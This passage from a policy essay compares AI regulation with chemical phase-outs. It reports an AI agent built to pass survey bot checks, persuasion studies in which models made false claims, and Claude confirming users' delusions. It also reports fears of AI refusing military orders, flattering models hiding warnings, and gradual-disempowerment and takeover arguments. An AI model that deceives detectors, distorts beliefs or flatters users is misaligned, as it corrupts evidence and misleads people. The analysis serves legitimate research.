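This history gives good reason to think the law can keep up with changes in AI, but it is less help with checking compliance. A laboratory can test for the fluorine in PFAS, but two AI models with nearly identical designs may behave differently, and a single model can tutor students patiently or just give them answers, depending on its instructions. A regulator that defined AI products by their effects would have to test each one, though the tests could be quick. Software can put 10,000 homework questions to a chatbot in an afternoon, whereas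 toxicologists often need two years to find out whether a chemical causes cancer in rats.

### Chips and data centres as control points

Advanced AI also needs specialised chips, data centres and a great deal of electricity. Only a few companies can make the best chips, just as only a few made CFCs. Large data centres are about as hard to hide as oil refineries. Governments already treat chips as something to control. China's draft export controls cover some AI chip designs as well as models, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

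Control over chips works best on training. Mistral trained Large 3 on about 3,000 H200s, according to The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model*. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, that many chips would need about 96 days to reach the European threshold and more than two and a half years to reach the Californian one. To reach the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 96 days, a developer would need about 30,000 H200s, enough for the chipmaker to notice. They would draw nearly 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes, and the power company would notice that too.

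American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China come closest to testing this approach. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, on an AI conference in Shanghai, describes their effect as "real constraint, real workarounds". Amazon's comparison of models fits that description. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model with open weights, scored highest of all the models on one public coding test, at 77.9%. On a test of scientific work, it scored 35.7%, compared with 67.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

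Restrictions on one country only partly show what a worldwide limit could do, because Chinese companies could look for the same chips elsewhere. A worldwide limit on sales would still leave the chips that people already own. TBS News reports that even the American guidance on overseas subsidiaries lets existing data centres keep operating. Installed chips are like the CFCs left in old refrigerators, although the chips become obsolete much sooner.

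Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Large 3 fits on a single server of H200s, according to LLM Stats, and such a server usually holds eight chips. Mistral therefore needed about 375 times as many chips to train the model as a customer needs to run one copy, and inspectors could not hope to find every server of that size. The compact version of Ergo would also fit in the same server's memory, though it may not run well there at first because Amazon optimised it for its own chips, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

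However, a whole country could not depend on a few hidden servers. If one server can support 500 office workers, an economy with 30 million office workers relying on AI would need 60,000 servers, with 480,000 chips and about 600 megawatts of electricity, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. A government that closed the large data centres could end most of that use without finding every hidden copy.

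Small models weaken this form of control. Alongside Large 3, Mistral released models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters for local devices. When compressed, the smallest needs only a few gigabytes of memory and could run on a recent phone, while the largest of the three could run on a good laptop. They can't do the long software projects that Ergo can, but they may be good enough for a teenager's homework. Closing the data centres could therefore force software companies to do those projects without AI while teenagers went on using it for homework.

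## When a harm weakens the means of detecting it

No government will close data centres or restrict AI tutors until somebody has noticed a harm, and some harms weaken people's ability to notice them. Carbon monoxide from a faulty boiler makes people drowsy and confused, so the people breathing it may be the last to realise something is wrong. An alarm can save them because the gas does not impair it.

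A slow harm to a whole society could go unnoticed for similar reasons. It could damage the people who would notice it, the data they would use, or the institutions that collect those data and act on them. Among the harms people fear from AI, the clearest candidate is epistemic erosion, a decline in a society's ability to find out what is true, because it may also make the society less able to detect the decline.

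### How Clair Patterson found a clean sample

In the late 1940s Clair Patterson, then a graduate student in Chicago, began measuring tiny amounts of lead in minerals to help work out the age of the Earth. His results were consistently far too high because the laboratory's air, dust, glassware and chemicals all contained lead. He later built one of the first ultra-clean laboratories, at the California Institute of Technology, and dated the Earth at about 4.55 billion years.

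Doctors who measured lead in blood had the same problem but did not know it. They treated a level as normal if most healthy people had it, although nearly everyone had absorbed lead from petrol, paint and other products. Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's physician, took such levels as evidence that lead in the body was natural.

To show otherwise, Patterson needed samples from before the contamination. He and his colleagues found them in Greenland, where each year's snow buries the last. Snow from the 1960s held about 200 times as much lead as ice from around 800 BC, and the steepest rise came after 1940. Researchers later used ancient bones from Peru to make a similar comparison for lead in the human body.

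Lead impairs thinking, but not enough to stop people from discovering that it does. McFarland and colleagues estimate that even Americans who had more than 30 µg/dL of lead in their blood as children lost about 7.4 IQ points on average, so many people could still do chemistry. The chemists' instruments also worked equally well regardless of how lead had affected people's thinking.

Records kept for other reasons also helped. McFarland and colleagues' estimates for the years before 1976 relied on leaded petrol figures that the US Bureau of Mines had collected since 1933. Scientists discovered the ozone hole partly through routine measurements in Antarctica.

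Most studies of what AI does to people rely on what people say and write. AI can now produce convincing imitations of both.

### Survey answers from machines

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that fills in online surveys. For each survey, he gave the agent an invented person's age, education, income and home state. The agent kept a record of its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent with them. It moved the mouse, typed one letter at a time and made spelling mistakes.

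The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 trials of the questions researchers use to catch bots and careless people. When told to type 17 if it was human or the first five digits of pi if it was an AI model, it typed 17 every time. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly.

Westwood then looked at seven national polls, averaging about 1,600 respondents, from the last week of the 2024 American presidential campaign. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents favouring one candidate would have been enough to change who was ahead. The agent could also usually guess what an experiment was testing. Such fake participants might give researchers the result they expected, which they are less likely to question than a surprising one.

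Machine responses can hide a change in opinion even if nobody intends them to. Suppose 50% of workers say they could do their job without AI, and two years later only 46% say so. In both surveys, 30% of the responses come from machines, half of which say yes each time. The first survey still gives 50%, but the second gives

0.7 × 46 + 0.3 × 50 = 47.2%

A real decline of 4 points therefore appears as a decline of 2.8 points. The sample size needed to detect a change is inversely proportional to the square of the change, so researchers would need (4 / 2.8)² ≈ 2.04 times as many responses. For an 80% chance of detecting the decline at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 5,000 responses per survey instead of 2,450.

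A bigger sample helps only if the machines' share and their answers stay the same. If the first survey had no machine responses, and 60% of the machines in the second said yes, the second result would be

0.7 × 46 + 0.3 × 60 = 50.2%

The decline has vanished. Collecting more responses in the same way would only make the researchers more confident that nothing had changed.

### How many responses are fake

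The share of fake responses seems to depend heavily on where researchers recruit. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people surveyed in person. They kept the five that caught many agents and very few people. Only 2.4% of the in-person group failed any of these. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% among workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The other five platforms were below 20%, so the 30% in the example would be unusually high.

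Some of those who failed may have pasted in text. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in one pilot study tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Some of them may have been consulting a chatbot, but copying or pasting does not prove it.

Zhang and colleagues also asked participants to rate how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 in person. Removing the suspicious responses lowered the Mechanical Turk average to 1.22, which closed about three quarters of the gap, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

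One expert who knew all the tests in advance built an agent that passed four of the five and did not attempt the other. The agent cost $6.23 per survey, while human participants earned $1. At that price nobody would use it to make money from surveys, but a government that wanted to sway a poll might well pay it.

Other researchers think the danger is exaggerated. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and 16% of those from Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were so poor that the lead author suspects they came from old-fashioned bots. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders test its detector.

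In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out that Westwood has withheld his own code. They argue that passing a single survey is much easier than maintaining a believable account on a platform that monitors its users' devices and habits over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but Zhang and colleagues' low figure for Prolific supports their argument, at least for well-run platforms.

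Open surveys have no such protection. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one launched in September 2025, for which the researchers expected about 60 responses. It had 32 after three weeks and 2,334 a week later, most of them probably written by AI. A jump that large was easy to notice, but the researchers might not have noticed 30 fake responses.

Face-to-face interviews remain almost free of the problem. *Public opinion trends in American society* makes this point about two long-running US surveys, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies. As long as someone funds such interviews, researchers can use them to check online survey results.

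### AI-written text in scientific papers

Scientific writing is a closer parallel to Patterson's search for a clean sample. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, words that AI models use unusually often, such as "delve" and "underscore", have become much more common in papers. Researchers can estimate how many papers had help from AI by comparing how often these words appear with how often they would have appeared without AI. But they have had to assume the second figure since 2022, because they can no longer observe it.

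Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, counted such words in 207,111 papers. They used papers from before 2020 to measure how often astronomers wrote these words unaided, and 392 papers that disclosed AI use to measure how often the words appear in assisted writing. By their main estimate, 54% of papers from 2025 show traces of AI, up from 20% the year before. This estimate assumes that without AI the words would have kept becoming slightly more common, as they had before 2020. If their unaided use had levelled off instead, the figure could be as high as 80%. Only 0.81% of the 2025 papers disclosed using AI.

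*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) examined nearly 1.2 million papers and estimated that 89% of those from December 2025 had help from AI. This estimate may be too high because the method checks whether a word appears anywhere in a paper, and longer papers are more likely to contain any given word. When Saad and Ting applied the method to their astronomy papers using neutral words such as "galaxy" and "redshift", it wrongly indicated AI in 51% of them. When Holzwarth and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing passages of equal length, 68% of passages from discussion sections showed signs of AI.

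The evidence is also weakening as AI use spreads. In 2023, AI-assisted astronomy papers used the telltale words 3.5 times as often as other papers, but by 2026 only 1.5 times as often. Authors have learned to avoid the best-known of these words. Holzwarth and colleagues add that some people who don't use AI may be picking up its vocabulary, which would further reduce the difference.

None of this shows that the science is worse. Almost all the astronomers who disclosed using AI said it had helped with grammar, clarity or language, which benefits people writing in a second language. But it would be hard to find out later whether AI had changed how scientists reason if few of them still wrote without it. Papers from before 2022 survive, but they are a poorer baseline than old Greenland ice is for lead, because scientific writing would have kept changing without AI, while lead in the snow would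 have stayed low without industry.

### Persuasion and false beliefs

AI could also change what people believe, including whether they think there is a problem. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted about nine minutes and moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. A month later, the researchers followed up with people who had talked to GPT-4o and found that 36–42% of the effect remained.

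The models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but this also made them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims were probably a side effect, because telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. When the researchers limited AI to human typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it, so its advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply.

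A company whose AI was doing harm could use this ability to argue, in millions of conversations at once, that the AI was safe. The experiments suggest that such a campaign could change some minds. But the participants were paid, and few people may choose to argue about politics with a chatbot in their own time.

False beliefs can also take hold without a campaign. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, used Claude to classify 1.5 million of its own conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, about one in 1,300, Claude's answers had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief.

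Most of these users gave no sign of regret. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief got higher ratings than average. Conversations got lower ratings when users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, such as by sending a message it had drafted and then regretting it. A company that relied on user ratings would therefore notice the regretted messages but count the conversations that led to false beliefs as successes.

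The study's rates are rough. The researchers looked at each conversation in isolation, so they could not see what people had believed before or did afterwards. Claude's classifications were usually close to those of human raters, but a model might miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Anthropic also controls the data, much as Kehoe's laboratory controlled research on safe levels of lead. Unlike Kehoe, Anthropic published an unwelcome result, and it released the instructions it gave the model so that other companies could repeat the study.

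### How AI can help find the truth

AI can also correct false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that a short conversation with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. Later research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. Whether such conversations make the public better informed will depend on what operators want their chatbots to do.

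With AI, people can check far more claims than they could alone. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, a model with access to web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The comparison with human ratings was essential, because checking one AI model against another will not reveal an error that both make.

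Forecasting has a stronger check, because people can eventually compare forecasts with what happened. AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people, and could help warn of a slow harm before it shows up in surveys.

### What it would take to hide a harm for good

A harm could stay hidden permanently if it affected every instrument that might reveal it, left nobody less exposed for comparison, and left no physical record of the time before it. Lead contaminated almost everyone, but it did not meet the other conditions.

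AI is far from affecting every means of detecting its harms. The Chinese students' decline showed in their exams, though not in their homework, and hospitals can still test doctors with the AI switched off. People also differ widely in how much they use AI. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 28% of biomedical papers from Britain in 2025 had help from AI, compared with 85% from South Korea. Even if everyone used AI, researchers could pay volunteers to stop for a few months, whereas people exposed to lead could not temporarily remove it from their bones. Such an experiment would show less about people who had grown up with AI and never learned to work without it.

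For AI dependence, the physical record is the weakest protection. Greenland's ice preserved evidence of lead pollution without anyone planning it. No similar record shows how well people in 2021 could follow an argument or judge a source. Old exam papers, recordings and survey answers survive, but they cover only what somebody thought to test, record or ask at the time.

Present evidence therefore shows that some kinds of detection are becoming slower, more expensive and easier to dispute. It falls well short of showing a harm that nobody could ever detect, but these changes could be enough to do lasting damage. In the earlier example of rising costs, society never gave up AI if the harm took three years to show.

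## The argument that AI could remove the power to reverse course

People who notice a harm in time still need the power to stop it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could take that power away even if no AI system ever tried to seize it. Their argument is a projection about a society nobody has observed, in which AI does nearly all the work that people do now.

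### The argument step by step

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims, which build on one another.

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.

2. Two things keep them that way. People act deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They are also needed. A government whose workers fall ill or emigrate loses their labour and their taxes, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to look after them.

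3. As AI replaces human work and thought, both protections weaken. A strike costs an employer nothing if the strikers' work no longer matters.

4. Some of these systems already reward things that are bad for people, such as addictive apps. AI may be better than people at earning those rewards.

5. Losses spread from one system to another. A company that has replaced its staff can spend the savings on lobbying, and a friendlier government may then let it replace more.

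6. If all these systems drift away from what people want, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events.

The second claim is the most original. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate how much being needed protects them, because no society has ever had to do without that protection.

They distinguish two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than before while their share of influence shrinks. For example, if human incomes doubled while the economy grew tenfold, people's share of total income would fall from all of it to a fifth. In absolute disempowerment, people could not meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or they would have no say in how the state treated them.

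Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of human influence effectively irreversible because people would need influence to regain it. Repairing one system also makes people depend more on another. If wages disappeared, a government could tax AI companies and pay everybody an income, but people would then depend entirely on a government that no longer depended on them. The researchers suggest measuring human influence, limiting AI's role in important decisions and giving people better ways to take part in politics. They concede that these measures may only delay the loss.

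The process might begin while people still hold the jobs. Sharma and colleagues expect workers to compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the people in those teams mostly approve what the AI proposes, and the teams win because they are faster, important work could stop reflecting human values before anyone is dismissed.

### Which steps have evidence

The labour share, the part of business income that goes to workers as pay and benefits, is an obvious place to look for evidence of the third step. In the United States it fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Phillips (2026) reports in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* that it was 66.2% at the end of 1960. A different measure, pay and benefits as a share of all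 domestic income, was 49.6% in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) says 2026 may be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

Most of the decline in labor's share of income came too early for today's AI to have caused it. The Federal Reserve's Michael Barr dates its start to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), and the share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010. The economist Gregory Daco says in Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026) that even the recent productivity gains predate AI. Economists also disagree about how much of the long decline comes from weaker bargaining power, automation or changes in how businesses record their income, according to International Business Times' *American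 Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). AI may have caused some of the latest drop, but these figures cannot establish whether it did.

The labour share compares the income of workers with that of owners, who are also people. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that everybody has one brain to work with, but a few people own most of the capital. A falling labour share is therefore a sign that influence is becoming more concentrated, not that people in general are losing it to AI.

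Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments neglect people they do not need, and cite rentier states, which live mainly on oil or other resources instead of taxes on their citizens' work. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing the use of AI, makes the same comparison and argues for passing the tax before governments lose their reason to do so. But the paper overstates the case when it claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia is better evidence of relative disempowerment than of poverty, because its citizens are fairly well off but cannot vote for their national government. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, has remained wealthy and democratic. This suggests that good institutions can survive large oil revenues, though Norway never stopped needing workers.

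There is a little evidence for the fourth step, such as the high ratings that Claude's users gave to conversations in which they seemed to adopt a false belief. Nobody has evidence for the last two steps, in which losses spread between systems until people have no influence left. It also isn't clear what researchers should measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says the field still needs a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

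### Formal models

Economists have begun to work out the political part of the argument in mathematics. Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, divide society into people who own capital and people who live on wages. Automation moves income from workers to owners, which makes a revolt more likely to succeed. If the government does nothing about it, the regime survives with probability

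(1/β) × (workers' share of income ÷ owners' share of income)

where β stands for the strength of the threat of revolt. Suppose β is 3. If workers receive 60% of income, the regime has a 50% chance of surviving. If their share falls to 40%, its chance drops to about 22%.

A government that serves the owners can respond by slowing automation, sharing income with workers or repressing them. Sharing becomes more expensive as automation advances, while repression costs a fixed fraction of output. Once there is enough capital, the government therefore chooses repression, unless the threat of revolt is weak or repression is very expensive. This holds even if companies invent new kinds of work for people.

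The same reasoning leads owners in a democracy to support a coup. When capital is very plentiful, they prefer one if the highest tax rate that voters can impose is above

1 − (1 − χ)(1 − R)

where R is the fraction of output that repression costs and χ is the chance that it fails. If repression costs 20% of output and fails one time in ten, the threshold is a tax rate of 28%. If AI surveillance cut the cost to 10%, the threshold would be 19%, and owners would turn against democracies with lower taxes. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that AI could make repression cheaper but leave this out of their model.

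The model supports Kulveit and colleagues' claim that people lose political power when the economy needs them less. In the model, however, that power goes to other people, not to AI. The model assumes that nobody both works and owns capital, and that owners can act as a group. But many workers own shares through their pensions, so they would gain something from automation and lose something in a revolt.

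*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models the loss of skills. It assumes that learning takes practice, that people forget what they don't practise, and that they need some existing ability to learn more. Once AI passes about 0.85 on the model's capability scale, human ability collapses and does not recover. In the model, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI preserves most of their ability.

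Both results are hard to reconcile with the cases described earlier. The collapse is permanent largely because of the third assumption, but a Finnish accountant who had never learned the work managed to pick it up. The Polish doctors, whom the paper cites as evidence, found fewer adenomas even though they did far more than 20% of their examinations without AI.

Other models assume their conclusions. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as people's share of the total labour income of people and AI, then assumes that human wages fall exponentially as AI does more of the work. By that definition, even a person who owned all the AI would have no economic power. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) sets out conditions under which an AI system has become a society's effective centre of control. These conditions could help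 people recognise that this had happened, but not predict whether it will.

### What the chemical bans depended on

Kulveit and colleagues give no timetable, but their argument suggests an order in which people would lose the means of reversal. The economic need for people would disappear first, because companies can replace workers without any change in the law. Strikes would lose their force, and governments would collect less tax from wages. Independent expertise would probably weaken next, as fewer people trained for it and AI did more of the measuring. Elections, courts and legislatures could formally remain long after that. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a possible future of this kind, in which people can still vote but real power has moved elsewhere.

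The chemical bans relied mainly on the means of reversing course that, according to this argument, AI would remove later. Clair Patterson and other scientists revealed the lead in people's bodies, an elected Congress passed the Clean Air Act, and a court upheld the limits on lead in petrol. The state's need for healthy workers seems to have mattered less. Asbestos, for example, mostly kills people after they retire, so a government interested only in labour and taxes would have had little reason to ban it.

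Kulveit and colleagues could answer that elections and courts grew out of that need. English kings gave Parliament much of its power because they wanted money that only taxpayers could supply. If so, the institutions might eventually disappear once the need was gone, but they could outlast it by a long time, as the British monarchy has outlived its original purpose by centuries.

The end of leaded petrol is a rough test of whether governments that need their people less also protect them less. The last three countries to sell it were Algeria, Iraq and Yemen, whose governments had long relied on oil revenue. That fits the argument about rentier states. But Iraq and Yemen were also at war, and the rich Gulf oil monarchies had already stopped selling leaded petrol.

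### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' are implausible because they leave out conflict. These accounts describe many ways a loss of influence could reinforce itself but hardly any ways it could provoke a reaction. People have often fought back against technologies that threatened their livelihoods. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811–1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in 1830, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

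Countries would also respond differently. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's government keeps tighter control over its companies. A global loss of influence would require all of these approaches to fail. Jedlička adds that the prediction might not come true if enough people believed it and forced a change of course before the technology arrived. He calls such a change a "social singularity". The American votes against data centres in November 2026 are a modest sign that he is right to expect resistance.

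His examples give less reassurance that resistance would work. The British government sent troops against the Luddites, and the looms stayed in use. The screenwriters won limits on AI, but the studios still needed writers. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a similar contrast. Mexico repressed miners who feared losing their jobs to machines, while American authorities found new ways to compensate miners after the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943, when the country could not do without coal. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed while employers still need the people resisting, but the harm is also hardest to see then.

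Jedlička accepts part of this argument. He writes that a government might suppress an uprising and so make a society's path permanent. He also warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of assuming that people will escape this danger because they escaped earlier ones.

### Who would still hold power

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that a few people would probably end up with most of the power. AI systems do not own capital, so if wages disappeared, the income would go to human owners. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it. The leaders of governments and AI companies would have strong reasons to keep control, and AI advisers could warn them if they were losing it. He guesses that everyone losing power even though AI does what people want is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI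 with the wrong goals. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, similarly predicts that people will keep the power to vote, regulate AI and redistribute what it earns.

Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's essay that ownership and taxation work only while the state enforces them, so people would depend on the state more than they do now. Another commenter wrote that the theft of a pension could leave a pensioner hungry, whereas someone with a job who lost their savings could still live on their wages. Kulveit also doubts that formal power would remain real power. British officials still collect customs duties in the King's name, but the King has little say in how the government spends them.

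A third commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded after a civil war, and James II was driven from the throne. The objection is fair, and it supports Jedlička's expectation of open conflict rather than a slow decline that nobody resists.

States would probably keep their ability to use force, but citizens might lose an important check on it. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police willing to obey. In October 1989, East German forces let tens of thousands of demonstrators march through Leipzig, and the Berlin Wall fell a month later. Armed drones might carry out orders that human forces would not. An AI model could in principle refuse an order too, but the Pentagon excluded Claude partly because it feared such refusals, so armies may choose systems that always obey. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI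 Risks* warns that people might not notice a gradual loss of control over military AI until they had given up their authority. No government is known to have lost control of its army or courts to AI.

### Whether AI could help people coordinate

Davidson is also optimistic because the loss would be slow, so people would understand the problem better as it developed and could use AI to help solve it. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them negotiate and keep agreements. These are good reasons to expect some response, but it may come too late if giving up AI becomes harder in the meantime.

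Davidson himself describes how coordination could fail. One country's AI might have to inspect the code and training data of another country's AI to confirm that it would keep a promise. The second country would refuse, because it could not be sure that the inspecting AI was trustworthy either. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could check compliance more easily, since anyone can sample the air. AI companies might also prefer to sell models that flatter their customers, and then leaders might never hear the warnings Davidson expects them to receive.

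One of Kulveit's co-authors added that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards. Leaders who refused such bargains might lose to those who accepted.

### Whether the loss would be permanent

Under the standard in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way ever to regain it. Dependence on AI does not by itself meet this standard.

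Kulveit and colleagues make a reasonable case that people could lose influence if AI becomes able to replace nearly all human work, and they show why several means of recovery might weaken at once. They do not show that all of these means would disappear or that no new ones would emerge, so the permanence of the loss is closer to an assumption than a finding. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* asserts that the change becomes irreversible once people can no longer contest it. This is true by definition if people have lost every way of contesting the change, but the paper would have to show that this had happened. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes a more cautious claim. It defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to set and reset its goals, and says losing that capacity may be irreversible "in extreme scenarios".

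There is no historical precedent for a permanent loss of control to AI either. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* compares gradual loss of control to the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. Traders had spent years handing decisions to algorithms when American share prices collapsed within minutes, wiping out almost $1 trillion, then rebounded in less than half an hour. The crash shows that a slow change can end in sudden failure, but the quick recovery is evidence against assuming that such failures are permanent.

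If Davidson is right and a few people end up in control, they will still grow old, quarrel and make mistakes, as past dictators did. Those weaknesses have often given everyone else a chance to regain power. AI might help a regime survive these weaknesses by replacing the officials and soldiers who could desert it, but no regime has yet tried to govern without officials and soldiers.

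## Which tools of the chemical phase-outs could work for AI

Governments still have officials, courts and workers who can do their jobs without AI, so they could prepare now for a time when they want to use less of it. The chemical phase-outs relied on schedules, independent measurement, exemptions, payments and, for asbestos, lawsuits. Most of these tools have rough counterparts in the AI laws and proposals of late 2026. But most of the American proposals are meant to stop AI from helping to build weapons, attacking computers or escaping its developer's control. They would do little for a hospital that was losing staff who can work without AI.

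### Limits that rise instead of falling

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers preserve human agency by agreeing on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The Montreal Protocol settled all of these questions for CFCs and lowered its limits to zero. Because OpenAI's limits could rise, they would control the growth of AI capability rather than phase AI out.

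OpenAI wants to measure capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigned to the words that actually came next. For two words with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

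Computing thresholds become outdated as engineers learn to do more with less computing. Perplexity avoids this problem, and a member of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, prefers it for that reason (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his own company's figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, but he thinks it has serious drawbacks as a limit. It misses much of what makes a model capable, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. A limit would therefore push companies to do more reinforcement learning. Companies could also game the measure. Ivanov points out in *At fixed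 perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that a model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, but it could still be extremely capable.

Ivanov also estimated how much a limit would slow progress. Using 19 open-weight models, he modelled how scores on a general capability index depended on perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If that pattern held under a limit, models would take about two years to improve as much as they now do in one. Ivanov warns that it might not hold, because companies that could no longer improve perplexity would put more effort into everything else.

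Even a perfect limit on capability would leave today's models, and any dependence on them, in place. If the limits depend on how capable AI is relative to people, as OpenAI's wording could imply, they should tighten when people lose skills, even if AI has not improved. A perplexity score could not show when people had lost skills, because it measures only the model.

The draft SAFE AI Act would make limits on AI development legally binding. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would let CAISI, a federal body that tests AI, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also require human oversight of AI development, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill has a Republican sponsor as well as Democratic ones, but it is still a discussion draft. Most of its measures would start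 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants legal limits on how fast AI is developed. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) addresses when developers build AI above a given level of capability, and focuses on reducing the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

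Slower progress might still reduce dependence indirectly by giving schools and employers time to adjust. To limit dependence directly, a government would have to regulate use, for example by requiring doctors to do a minimum share of examinations unaided. None of these proposals regulates use, and nobody knows what the minimum share should be. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that even half might not be enough.

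### What outside auditors could measure

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes its four layers as controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. The accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The White House has since given the companies until 31 December to hire their auditors.

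The auditors may have trouble deciding what to test. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a blueprint for federal rules and warned that third-party audits relied on methods that did not yet exist.

Several proposals would put outside checks into law. None had passed by early December.

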